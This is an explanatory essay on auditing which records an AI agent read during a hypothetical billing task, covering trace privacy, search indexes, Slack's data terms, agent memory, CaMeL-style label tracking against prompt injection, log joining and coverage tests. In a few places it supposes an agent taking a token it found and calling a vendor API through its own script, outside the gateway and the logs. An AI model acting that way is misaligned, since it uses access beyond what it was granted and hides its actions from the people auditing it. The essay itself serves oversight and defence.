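A full trace of Dana's task would contain the visit summary, messages from two Slack channels and part of a private conversation between her colleagues. Anthropic states that it does not mask personal data or credentials in its local transcripts, so a password that an agent reads in a settings file is also stored there.

Traces also expose what employees do. In ChatGPT's business plans, an employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI still includes its messages in the compliance logs. Anthropic offers administrators "Smart Reports" on how their organisation uses Claude. The default version omits names, but another links findings to individual employees, and Anthropic logs each time someone opens that version. A company that collects records to protect patients could also use them to rate its workers. Employees who fear this may move their work to personal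 accounts, where the company has no log.

One response is to redact the trace before storing it. Software can find invoice numbers and email addresses fairly well, but it may miss a phrase such as "the mayor's daughter". It may also remove the patient's number, which the privacy officer needs.

The company could instead store identifiers without content. An investigator could use the encounter's number to look up the summary in the EHR system, if nobody has edited it since. If a Slack message has been deleted, the investigator can't use its identifier to retrieve the text, and evidence of planted instructions may be gone. If the company also stored a hash of the text, the investigator could check whether the current version is the one the agent read, but couldn't recover an older one.

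Hashing the patient's number itself would give little protection, because anyone who has the list of 40,000 patient numbers can hash them all in well under a second and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but whoever holds the key can still identify every patient.

Restricted access keeps the full trace and limits who can open it. In ChatGPT, only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, while other administrators can grant access to certain less sensitive logs. This approach loses the least evidence, but someone could still steal the trace, or a court could order its disclosure. The restriction may not apply to the vendor's staff. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log of when its reviewers view a customer's content, but the log does not cover Enterprise accounts on claude.ai, Cowork or Claude in Chrome.

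Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but they don't establish which of these measures leaves enough detail for an audit. A reasonable compromise for a billing company is to keep full traces for about a month, with access limited to very few people, and to keep identifiers and hashes for six years. On 20 November, Dana's company could then still identify the encounter that the agent opened, but it couldn't reproduce a Slack message that someone had since deleted.

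## Copies of data that agents read outside the original system

If an agent reads text from a copy, the read may not appear even in complete logs from Slack and the EHR system. For example, GitHub can't record which files an agent opens in a cloned repository. Search indexes, an agent's memory and text pasted from one system into another cause the same problem, and they often last much longer than a clone.

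### How a search index works

Many companies use a search product that lets employees, and now agents, put one question to several systems at once. One common design copies the data in advance. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* calls the software that does this a synced connector, and mentions over 100 ready-made connectors for systems such as Salesforce, Google Drive and SAP. If Dana's company had an index of its Slack messages, it would work roughly like this:

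1. An administrator sets up the connector, which downloads every message it can reach.
2. The index divides the text into short passages and stores each one with its address and a list of the people who may see it.
3. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. The connector checks Slack from time to time for new, edited and deleted messages.
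5. When the agent asks why a 25-minute visit was billed as an hour, the index turns the question into numbers too. It finds the closest passages that Dana may see and gives their text to the agent.

Slack is involved only in the first and fourth steps. Suppose the connector copies 10,000 messages one night, and employees' agents query the index 500 times over the next month. If each answer draws on eight passages, the agents read passages 4,000 times, and Slack logs none of those reads. At best, its log shows that a connector downloaded the messages.

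Those 4,000 reads could involve 4,000 different passages, or the same eight passages 500 times each. If one of the messages contained a patient's diagnosis, the company would know that the index had a copy, but couldn't tell from Slack's log whether any agent had read it, or for which employee.

In an example from Microsoft, a user asks Copilot about a sales deal and gets a summary from Salesforce data without opening Salesforce. With a synced connector, Copilot reads a copy of the data, so Salesforce has no request to log when the user asks.

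### A synced copy and a live lookup

The alternative to copying the data is to query the original system each time. Glean, which sells workplace search, now does this for Slack. According to Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, it fetches messages when someone asks a question, processes them in memory and does not write them to an index.

If Dana asked Glean about the invoice, Glean would look up the Slack token she had approved and use it to send her query to Slack. Slack would return the matching messages she is allowed to see, and Glean would add details about people and channels before displaying the messages.

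| | Microsoft's synced connector | Glean's live Slack search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the agent's text comes from | Microsoft's index | Slack |
| Credential | Set up by an administrator for the organisation | The user's own token |
| Contact with the original system | During each sync | At each search |
| A message that someone has deleted | Readable until a sync removes it | Not returned |
| What the original system could log | The connector's downloads | Each search, its user and its results |

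The delay between syncs can mislead an investigator. If a colleague deleted a message about patient 4471 at 9:50 and the index had last synced at midnight, Dana's agent could still have read the indexed copy at 10:03. Someone searching Slack in November would not find the message and might wrongly conclude that the agent never read it. Permissions can also be out of date, so a person removed from a private channel in the morning may be able to search its messages until the next sync.

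Live lookup also has drawbacks. Glean's *Slack connector changes* notes that the speed and quality of results depend on Slack's search, which Glean can't override. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Slack app* warns that long research tasks may use up an employee's allowance of Slack requests.

The same product may work either way. OpenAI says that connecting a Google app to ChatGPT does not create a synced index for the user by default, but an administrator can set up indexing of Google Drive. OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync* describes how one service account copies files and their permissions for all enabled employees. The first copy can take from a few hours to a few days, and ChatGPT then keeps it up to date. OpenAI notes elsewhere that syncing can continue for other employees after one of them disconnects, so the copy might remain after Dana disconnects her account.

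An investigator therefore needs to know which mode was on that day. If a Google Drive log shows no reads by ChatGPT, nobody may have asked about a file, or ChatGPT may have answered from its copy.

### Slack's restrictions on copying

Slack has pushed search vendors away from copying its data and towards looking it up live. Its developer terms (Slack, 2022) had no rule against long-term copies or indexes. Slack changed the terms on 29 May 2025, and the changes applied to existing apps from 30 June. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarises the new terms as a ban on bulk export, on persistent copies, archives and indexes, and on using the data in language models. However, while Slack's documentation forbids training on data from its Real-time Search API, it encourages developers to give search results to a model as context for an answer.

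Slack also limited how fast some apps can read messages. A commercial app outside its Marketplace, where Slack reviews apps before listing them, can now fetch at most 15 messages per request and make one request per minute. At that rate, copying 10,000 messages takes about 11 hours. An app that a customer builds for its own use can fetch 1,000 messages per request and make at least 50 requests per minute, so it can copy the same number in well under a minute. When the limits began, Slack exempted existing installations of the commercial apps.

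Slack offered the Real-time Search API as a replacement for bulk copying, and Glean now uses it. The API was in closed testing when Slack announced the new terms and became generally available in February 2026. Slack also replaced its single search permission with separate ones for public channels, private channels and two kinds of direct message. An administrator can therefore let an agent search public channels without exposing private conversations.

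Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presents all this as data protection, because bulk downloads could let an unvetted app take large amounts of private conversation, and a copy outside Slack can undermine controls such as private channel membership. Slack applies the same reasoning to its own search product, which queries other companies' systems live so that the results and permissions are current, according to Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private*.

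The search vendor Glean told customers that the restrictions on Slack data would end up "hampering your ability to use your data with your chosen enterprise AI platform", in an email quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Glean objected that customers could now reach their own messages only one query at a time, with results limited by the quality of Slack's search. Another vendor, SearchUnify, told a customer about the restrictions and offered to disable its Slack integration. National Law Review reports that many in the industry suspected Salesforce, which owns Slack, of keeping the data for its own AI products.

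The concern about outdated permissions is real. But the risk from unvetted apps can't explain the whole policy, because Glean's app is in the Marketplace and its customers still need a documented exception from Slack for long-term indexing. Salesforce also sells AI agents that compete with products like Glean's, so the rule helps its business whatever the motive. Glean has since adopted the new API but still stresses that customers own their data.

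The terms' effect on a company's own software is less clear. In May 2025, Slack said that customers building internal apps faced no restrictions on accessing their data. In August, National Law Review warned that companies with internal language models built on Slack archives would have to redesign them. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that the section on data access applies only to third parties, and added wording about temporary caching and storage required by law. Dana's company therefore has a better case for an index it builds itself than for one it buys, but it should check its contract before relying on that.

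### What live search does for visibility

With live search, every question reaches Slack under the user's authority. In the earlier count, Slack would receive at least 500 searches and could log all 4,000 results with the name of the employee behind each search. Slack's search response already includes each message's channel, time and permanent link, so Slack would have the details it needs for the log.

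As far as Slack's documentation shows, customers don't get this benefit yet, because no audit event lists search results. A single event with the returned message identifiers would provide the benefit without storing any message text.

Until then, the vendor's own records, such as OpenAI's compliance logs, matter more. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* says companies can audit its live connectors in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. These connectors currently cover services such as HubSpot, Notion and Google Calendar.

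An index with a good log could give an investigator more information than a live search that nobody logs. Under the new terms, Slack can observe each search, but vendors lose the copy of the data where they could have logged each passage an agent read from it.

### What an agent remembers

Some agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Suppose that on 6 October the billing assistant saves the note "Patient 4471's visit on 22 September lasted 25 minutes; the invoice was wrong." On 3 November, Dana's colleague asks the agent about the patient's complaints, and it answers from the note. The EHR system doesn't log this read because the agent doesn't contact it.

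If all thirty employees share the agent's memory, the colleague may learn something from a record that she has no permission to open in the EHR system. Revoking the agent's token wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need a token to read its own notes. A gateway also wouldn't detect the read if the application loads the notes directly into the model's prompt.

Memory can also draw on connected apps without anyone requesting it. According to OpenAI's help pages, when a user has Memory on, information read through connected Google apps may help personalise ChatGPT, subject to the user's settings and limits on the use of Google data.

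A company can treat an agent's memory as another data store. Each note should identify the record it came from and the task that created it, and have an expiry date. The application should log each time it gives the note to the model. For patient data, saving only the encounter's identifier would be simpler. The agent would then have to open the chart again, and the EHR system would check the current user's permissions and log the read.

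### Output pasted into another system

An agent's answer can become a copy too. Suppose the billing assistant finishes by posting the same sentence about patient 4471 in #billing-errors, which has 60 members. The EHR log still shows one read by Dana's account, and Slack doesn't log its members' ordinary reading, so the privacy officer can't tell from either log who has seen the length of the visit.

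If the company also indexes Slack, the next sync copies the sentence again. Another employee's agent can then find it in the index without opening the channel or the chart.

Deleting the original data may leave copies behind. If a company's deletion or compliance policy removes messages that Slack's AI used in a recap for one user, Slack also deletes the stored recap. But a summary that an automated workflow posts in a channel or adds to a canvas follows the company's ordinary retention settings, so it can outlast the messages it summarises.

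The agent could avoid most of this by posting "Invoice 20881 corrected" with a link to the encounter. A colleague who needs the details would open the chart, and the EHR system would log the access. The link should not contain the patient's name or number.

### Keeping the source with each passage

For an index, the most direct remedy is to store an identifier of the original record with every passage, and to log those identifiers whenever the index gives passages to an agent. If Dana's agent had searched an index instead of Slack, the log entry could look like this, with invented values:

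```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T10:03:20Z",
  "user": "user-118",
  "agent": "billing-assistant",
  "task": "9f2c",
  "last_sync": "2026-10-06T00:00:00Z",
  "passages": [
    { "source": "slack", "channel": "C0412", "message": "1791194580.000100" },
    { "source": "slack", "channel": "C0388", "message": "1791108200.000300" }
  ]
}
```

The investigator can look up both messages in Slack and see who received them. The investigator can tell from the sync time that the agent may have read an older version, and a hash of each passage could confirm this. At 100 bytes each, the identifiers for all 4,000 reads would take up 400 kilobytes.

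If the index combines five short messages into one passage, the log entry needs all five identifiers. If a search considers fifty passages but gives the agent eight, the log should mark only those eight as read. The list of passages read has to come from the search itself, not from the citations in the agent's answer.

Microsoft's synced connectors store each item's content, permissions, and details such as its title and address, so the index already holds much of the necessary information. A buyer should ask whether the log includes that information for each answer.

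### Labels that follow data through an agent

Source identifiers show what went into the model. To track where the information goes next, researchers use information flow control, which attaches labels to data and copies them to whatever the agent writes using that data. The visit summary might have the label "patient 4471; Dana may read". If the agent uses the summary to write a Slack message, the message gets the same label. Before the agent posts the message, the system compares the label with the channel's members and can block the post or record that the text came from the chart.

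*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a research system built this way. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first writes a short program to carry out the user's request. The second reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call tools. The software that runs the program records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them before every tool call.

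The group tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work and banking that include planted attacks. In the paper's revised version, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This suggests that tracking data through an agent doesn't have to make the agent much less useful. But the test measured completed tasks and resistance to attacks, so it doesn't show how accurately a privacy officer could answer questions using the labels.

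Labels become less precise when a model mixes sources. If one model call reads the chart, two Slack channels and the billing rule, nobody can reliably tell which source each part of its answer came from, so the safe choice is to give the answer all the labels. The pull request for the corrected rule would then be labelled as patient data even if it contained only code, and a strict system would block it. After a few such steps, nearly everything the agent writes has every label, and the labels no longer help anyone find the real leak.

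Matching text afterwards is a poor substitute because it can miss paraphrases. For example, "The consultation was over in under half an hour" shares hardly any words with a summary that gives the length of the visit as 25 minutes, but it reveals nearly the same thing.

CaMeL reduces the mixing by keeping values separate. A program can calculate the corrected amount from the visit's length and the billing rule, so the amount never gets a Slack message's label. This works less well for a free-text explanation that draws on everything the agent has read.

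A label also works only within the system that maintains it. If Dana copies the agent's answer into an email by hand, the label isn't copied with it unless the email system can receive and store labels. In an investigation, a label is best treated as a list of possible sources. If the message in #billing-errors has no label from patient 4471's chart, and the agent's software tracked every step, the company can rule the chart out as a source. A label from the chart shows only that the message may contain chart data, so someone still has to read the message to find out.

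## Joining the logs and measuring what is missing

By November, the evidence of Dana's task is spread over four SaaS logs, the agent's session trace and, if the company has one, a gateway. Each covers only part of the eight accesses. The privacy officer needs a single history and needs to know how much it leaves out.

### Building one access history

Companies usually do this work in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs from many sources and makes them searchable. There are five steps:

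1. Copy every log into one store before it expires, and keep the original entries unaltered.
2. Convert the entries to one schema, a common set of field names and codes.
3. Link each account name to the person or agent behind it.
4. Match each tool call in the session trace to the SaaS events it caused.
5. Keep every tool call and every event that has no match.

The third step needs a table that matches identities across systems, and someone has to maintain it. Dana is "dana-billing" on GitHub, W118 in Slack and user 118 in the EHR system, and NetSuite identifies her by an email address. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. The table also needs dates, because an administrator may later give a service account to a different agent.

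In the fourth step, one tool call may match several events, as when a single tool fetches both an encounter and its visit summary. Lost connections can also add events. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a client that loses its connection before the answer arrives has to send the call again under a new number (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The EHR system might then log two reads of a chart that the agent received once.

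Records left unmatched after the fifth step also need explaining. A tool call may have no matching event because the SaaS system doesn't log that kind of access, the entry has expired, the request never arrived, or the agent read a stored copy. MCP servers now specify how long a client may reuse the answers to some requests, including reads of "resources", the files and other data that a server offers. When an agent reuses one of these answers, the SaaS log records no new event.

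An event without a tool call is more worrying. If the EHR log shows a chart read under Dana's account at 10:10 and the session trace has no matching call, Dana may have opened the chart herself, or the agent may have found a route that nobody records. A company that discards unmatched events as noise could lose its only sign of such a route.

### Converting entries to a common schema

Even logs from one vendor can need converting. Microsoft puts identifiers for the user, the login session and the individual token into its access tokens, and copies them into five of its logs. These are the names that Microsoft lists for them:

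| Log | User | Login session | Token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entra sign-ins | User ID | Session ID | Unique Token Identifier |
| Exchange email | TokenObjectId | SessionID or AADSessionId | UniqueTokenId |
| Graph API activity | UserId | SessionId | SignInActivityId |
| SharePoint | UserObjectId | AADSessionId | UniqueTokenId |
| Teams | UserKey | AADSessionId | UniqueTokenId |

Across vendors, companies can convert to the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a free standard that gives security events common names and codes. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, by the director who led the framework's founding, counts over 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. In OCSF, the chart read at 10:08 could become this shortened record, with invented values:

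```json
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 2,
  "time": 1791281294000,
  "status_id": 1,
  "actor": {
    "user": { "uid": "118", "name": "Dana" },
    "app_name": "Billing assistant"
  },
  "api": { "operation": "Encounter.read" },
  "resources": [ { "type": "encounter", "uid": "4471/2026-09-22" } ],
  "metadata": { "correlation_uid": "9f2c" }
}
```

Class 6003 is API activity, activity 2 is a read, and status 1 is success. The last field holds the task number, which the company adds when it matches the event to the session trace.

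Two companies can follow OCSF and still store the same access differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives an example of an agent's tool call that records the agent in the user field. A company that copies it has to record Dana somewhere else, and a search for her as the user would miss the event. The example also uses activity number 1 for a tool call to a database server. In OCSF's API class, 1 means "create", so a SIEM that filters by number would count every such call as a creation, including reads.

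An analyst also has to search more than one event class. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an independent rendering of the schema, has separate classes for API activity, datastore activity and file hosting, and a read could reasonably belong to any of them. The March 2026 version of OCSF added optional fields for AI operations, which lmodel shows attached to API, datastore and process events. These fields cover details such as the model's name and how much text it processed, which don't help identify whose chart it opened.

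Conversion can't restore a missing value either. NetSuite's entry for the 10:09 read has no account number, so the resulting OCSF record would be correctly formatted but still lack one.

### Keys for matching a tool call to an event

| Key | What it connects | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace or request identifier | The steps of one request or task | A program along the way drops it, or the SaaS system doesn't log it |
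| Session identifier | Everything that follows from one login | One login covers several tasks |
| Token identifier | Everything done with one access token | Several tasks or agents use the same token |
| Account, object and time | Entries that look alike | Another event of the same kind falls close by |

The strongest key is an identifier that the agent's application creates and every later program copies. A web standard called Trace Context defines the format. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) includes this example:

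```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first pair of digits is the version. The long number identifies the whole trace, and the shorter one identifies the operation that made this call. If the billing assistant starts one trace per task, all eight accesses share the same long number, which can serve as the task number.

The last pair shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. Tracing systems often keep only a sample to save money, which is fine for finding slow requests. But a company that keeps one trace in ten will have no trace for nine out of ten tasks an investigator asks about, so sampling needs to be turned off for access records.

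MCP also numbers each call, but the number is a poor key for joining logs because a client may reuse it after receiving an answer, and two clients can use the same number at the same time. The client's name is also weak evidence, because the client supplies it and the protocol doesn't verify it.

### How far a trace identifier travels

For a perfect match, the identifier has to pass from the agent's application to the MCP server, then to the SaaS vendor's API, and then into the audit log. In late 2026, a company can't count on any of these steps.

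The July release of MCP reserves three field names for trace data, so different products should put it in the same place. The specification sets a format for the data but doesn't require clients to send it. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and developers have to pass the trace identifier along to join them.

Receiving the identifier isn't enough either. *Server Context*, Model Context Protocol's documentation for building servers in Ruby, says the trace fields will be left untouched, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system. The next step is forwarding these values into HTTP headers, which the protocol's accepted proposal on trace data leaves to a separate proposal.

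The last obstacle is that the SaaS log may not record the identifier. NetSuite's documented list of fields for MCP calls doesn't include a field for it, and the Slack and GitHub entries for Dana's reads don't contain one. Salesforce can store it among the custom values that a program sends with a request, and the IHE patterns for health records allow an identifier for each request.

Until more vendors log the trace identifier, the connector can link the agent's logs to the vendor's, because it handles both sides of the call. For each request to a SaaS system, it could record the incoming trace identifier with the outgoing account, object and exact time, plus any request number the vendor returns. An investigator could then match the records directly if the vendor's log includes that number, and would otherwise have far fewer entries to search.

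### Session and token identifiers

MCP no longer has a session identifier, and the specification warns servers not to treat an open connection as a session. Clients may send requests from unrelated tasks over the same connection, so a shared connection number in a server's log doesn't prove that two reads belonged to Dana's invoice query.

Microsoft's session identifier covers everything that follows from one interactive login. If Dana logs in once and gives an agent twenty tasks that day, all twenty may have the same session identifier. Each access token also has its own identifier. A company that requests a new token for every task could use the token identifier to tell tasks apart within Microsoft's systems.

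Microsoft's identifiers help its customers trace attacks that analysts used to follow through complicated joins between tables, "often with limited accuracy". Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who stole a user's login, then created applications through the Graph API to keep access and copy data. Joining logs from four vendors will be harder than joining logs from one. The identifiers are also missing from some Exchange entries that combine several actions or come from background processes.

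### Matching by time

When a log has none of these identifiers, the investigator has to match events by account, object and time. Suppose the session trace shows a channel read at 10:03, and clock differences could put the matching Slack event anywhere in a ten-second window. The match is safe only if no other event of the same kind falls in that window.

If unrelated events arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that at least one falls in a window of length w is:

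```
1 - exp(-r × w)
```

This follows from dividing the window into n short, equal slices. Each slice contains an event with probability r × w / n, so all n are empty with probability (1 - r × w / n) to the power n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(-r × w).

| Unrelated events of the same kind | Window | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 an hour | 10 seconds | 15% |
| 600 an hour | 10 seconds | 81% |
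| 600 an hour | 1 second | 15% |
| 600 within ten minutes | 10 seconds | Over 99.9% |

Sixty events an hour is a low rate for thirty employees with agents. If events occurred at that rate around each of Dana's eight accesses, the chance that none of the eight had a competing event would be about 26%. As the third row shows, better clocks help, but a window that is too short can exclude the true event.

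The last row is closer to how agents work. They make many calls in a burst and then stop, so an hourly average makes matching by time look safer than it is.

Knowing which record was read helps match log entries far more than knowing the time. Suppose agents read 600 charts an hour, spread evenly over 40,000 patients. The chance that an unrelated read of patient 4471's chart falls in a given ten-second window is about one in 24,000. Real reads cluster, since a disputed invoice may lead several employees to the same chart on the same morning, but the match would still usually be correct. A log that records only "encounters" doesn't identify the chart, and NetSuite's entry for 10:09 has the same problem.

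Time matching can also hide a missing event. If Slack never logged the read at 10:03 but a colleague's agent read a channel four seconds later under the same service account, the investigator would pair the wrong entries and see no gap.

### Dana's task as one history

Suppose the company uses Slack's MCP server on an Enterprise plan, GitHub without a stream, NetSuite through MCP, and an EHR app that Dana authorised. The connector uses her token for all four. In the table, "seen" means the SaaS log records Dana's account and exactly what the agent read or changed, and "partly seen" means the log has an entry but it lacks one of those two details.

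| Time | Access | Best available key | On 7 October | On 20 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Slack search | Dana, app, time | Partly seen (no results) | Partly seen |
| 10:03 | Read #billing-errors | Dana, app, channel, time | Partly seen (no messages) | Partly seen |
| 10:04 | Read #rule-changes | Dana, app, channel, time | Partly seen (no messages) | Partly seen |
| 10:06 | Cloned billing-rules | Token, repository, time | Partly seen (no version) | Unseen |
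| 10:08 | Read the encounter | Dana, app, encounter, time | Seen | Seen |
| 10:09 | Read account 7730 | Dana, time | Partly seen (no account) | Unseen |
| 10:11 | Corrected invoice 20881 | Dana, invoice, time | Seen | Seen |
| 10:14 | Pushed the rule and opened a pull request | Token, repository, time | Seen | Seen |

The day after the task, all eight accesses have an entry, but of the six reads, only the encounter is fully visible. This assumes the EHR system logs the encounter and its visit summary separately. By 20 November, two of the reads have disappeared from the SaaS logs.

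The session trace fills most of the gaps if the company kept its identifiers. It supplies the account number at 10:09, the code version at 10:06 and the task number, which none of the SaaS entries has. It can also supply the identifiers of the Slack messages, if Slack allows the company to store them. The trace may still not show which files a script opened in the cloned repository.

The privacy officer can be fairly sure about the encounter because the company's trace agrees with a log that the company doesn't control. In November, her only evidence for the account read is the company's trace, so how far she can trust it depends on how well the trace is protected against tampering.

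### How long a full history stays possible

A full history is possible only until the shortest-lived log expires, which in this example is one week after the task. The record of the clone disappears from GitHub on 13 October and the record of the account read disappears from NetSuite on 27 October, so both are gone when the privacy officer asks, 45 days after the task. Paying to store one log for longer doesn't preserve an access that was recorded only in another.

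Keeping some logs longer than others also distorts the remaining history. In Dana's example, the records of reads expire while those of changes are kept, so a history assembled months later would suggest that the agent read little and mostly made corrections.

The company can fix this only by copying the logs into its own store and keeping them all for the same length of time. That period should cover the longest time after which someone might ask about an event, which could be six years for patient data. The company has to keep the table of accounts and the register of agents for just as long. Someone also has to monitor the copying, because if it fails and nobody notices for nine days, the oldest Git events from those nine days are permanently lost.

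Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and organisations that use them, to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A billing assistant would probably not be on that list. Even for a listed system, the Act wouldn't require GitHub to keep its record of a clone for longer than a week, because GitHub's log belongs to neither the system's provider nor the organisation using it.

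Analysis after the event can recover very little of this. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test, with every agent's identifier removed, its agent-level attribution was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can identify which agent wrote a text, but not which charts the agent read first. Nian and colleagues also stress that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace, and that signing an old log can't show whether it was changed before it was signed.

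### Measuring coverage, fidelity and attribution

Nian and colleagues turn the question of how much is missing into numbers. Three of their measures apply directly to access logs:

```
action coverage rate     = accesses with at least one recorded field
                           / all relevant accesses

record fidelity          = average, over the recorded accesses, of
                           (required fields present / required fields)

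attribution completeness = accesses whose whole chain of responsibility
                           can be recovered / all relevant accesses
```

Fidelity averages the share of needed fields that each entry has, so it can differ from the overall share when accesses need different numbers of fields. Suppose one entry has both of the two fields it needs, and another has four of eight. Fidelity is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75, though the log contains only six of the ten needed fields.

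The chain of responsibility runs backwards from whatever made the request. For the 10:08 read, it could be the connector, the billing assistant and Dana. The paper counts only the unbroken part from the start of the chain, so an entry that identifies the connector and Dana but omits the billing assistant has a recovered length of one out of three. A reader can't tell from such an entry whether Dana used an agent, or which one.

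An access's recoverable fields can come from different logs, because the paper's definition counts everything that any entry preserves about the access. NetSuite's entry can supply the time and the user, for example, and the session trace can supply the account. Correctly matching entries from two mediocre logs can therefore raise fidelity without any vendor changing its product, but a wrong match fills a field with a false value.

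This also affects whether the company can check its rules. One rule is that agents may open an encounter only for a named billing query. By the paper's proposition about missing fields, that rule is undecidable from the EHR log alone. It becomes decidable once the company joins each read to a task in the session trace. A fourth measure is the share of its rules that a company can decide from its records, and this is probably the most useful measure to show a manager.

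The proposition is slightly too strict, because a missing field doesn't always prevent a verdict. Suppose a rule allows only billing staff to open encounters, and only for a named query. An entry with a nurse's account proves a violation even if the query is missing. Proving compliance would still require both fields.

Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what values from the formulas are good enough, and offer no evidence for setting those thresholds. They also haven't yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system, from its records to a verdict.

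### A test with planted accesses

These measures have a practical difficulty. To calculate coverage, a company has to know how many accesses took place, and the log is usually its only source for that number. A planted-access test gets around this by making accesses that the company already knows about:

1. Create test objects that nobody else uses, such as an invented patient, a quiet channel and a dummy invoice.
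2. Have an agent read and change them through its normal connectors, and record each access outside both the agent and the SaaS systems.
3. Wait at least a day for late entries.
4. Collect the logs through the company's ordinary process.
5. Compare them with the list.

Suppose the company plants 200 accesses, 50 in each of four systems, and requires five fields for each access: person, agent, object, operation and time. It finds entries for 150 of them, and 600 of the 750 required fields in those entries have a value. Coverage is 150 / 200 = 0.75, and fidelity is 600 / 750 = 0.80. Dividing the totals gives the right fidelity here because every access needs the same five fields.

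| System | Accesses planted | Accesses logged | Fields present | Coverage | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack, through the Web API | 50 | 0 | None | 0 | No entries |
| GitHub clones | 50 | 50 | 200 of 250 (no agent) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| EHR system | 50 | 50 | 250 of 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Billing system | 50 | 50 | 150 of 250 (no agent or object) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 600 of 750 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

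The table shows that Slack's log is missing every read and the other logs are missing none, so the company needs to change only one connector. The totals alone would make it look as if a quarter of entries were being lost at random across all the systems. If the required chain is just the agent and the person, attribution completeness is 50 / 200 = 0.25, and only those same 50 accesses have all five fields. The company could therefore fully answer a question like the privacy officer's for only a quarter of the accesses, far fewer than 0.75 or 0.80 would suggest.

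The test objects have to be unique because unrelated reads of a shared object can be mistaken for the agent's, which is also why matching by time is unreliable. Suppose the agent had read busy channels instead, and the company had matched entries by time in a ten-second window. With 60 unrelated channel reads an hour in the log, about 8 of the 50 missing reads would have been wrongly matched, and coverage would have been measured as 0.79. With 600 an hour, it would have been about 0.95.

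A log can also record all 50 planted accesses and still be incomplete. One that randomly loses 6% of its entries would do so about one time in twenty. For patient charts, it is worth planting several hundred accesses, since an agent can make them in minutes.

The test should resemble real work and include awkward cases: a search that returns several objects, a refused request, a bulk query, a call the client has to send twice, and two employees using the same agent. Even then, it covers only the routes somebody thought to include, so it wouldn't reveal an agent that copies a token and calls the EHR vendor's API from its own script. To find one, the company has to check the SaaS log events that match no tool call.

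### Where to keep the main record

Every log is incomplete, so a company has to choose one as its main record and use the others to correct it. There are serious arguments for choosing the SaaS system's log, the gateway's log or the agent platform's log.

The request for the chart reaches the EHR system whether the agent goes through a gateway, runs a script with a token it found, or clicks through Dana's browser. The SaaS vendor therefore knows what it returned, and the agent can't edit the vendor's log. A vendor can also make such logs much easier to join, at least among its own products, as Microsoft does with its identifiers. But Dana's task involves four vendors with different log formats, and her company can't make any of them add a field. The vendors also can't log what the agent reads from a copy of their data.

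A gateway gives the company one log format, one retention period and a record of refused calls. Nian and colleagues argue that a system can both observe actions as they happen and create protected evidence of them only by intercepting them during execution. They rate interception as directly supporting four of their five requirements. The exception is responsibility, because an interception layer usually records the immediate caller and its session but may miss the people and agents earlier in the chain. The main objection is still that calls that bypass the gateway don't appear in its log.

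The agent platform has the most complete account of a task. It is the only place where an investigator can find Dana's instruction, all eight calls, the work of sub-agents, and reads from the agent's memory or a stored copy. MCP is moving in this direction, as its July release discourages new use of the protocol's own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry instead. However, this makes the agent's operator responsible for the evidence against it. A company whose employees use five different agents would also have five main records, each holding sensitive text.

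Nian and colleagues conclude that no single point is enough. They list as an open problem how several parties, each holding part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding all of it. The hospital, the billing company and their vendors are in roughly that position. According to AWS, the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started working together to connect security logs with traces, which may help somewhat.

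For patient records, the EHR log seems to be the best main source. It covers the most access routes, and an event in it that matches no tool call is the clearest warning of an agent outside the company's control. The Slack and NetSuite logs are less suitable because they may omit a read or the object that was read. For those tools, the gateway's record has to be the main source, provided that the company keeps the SaaS credentials only in the gateway.
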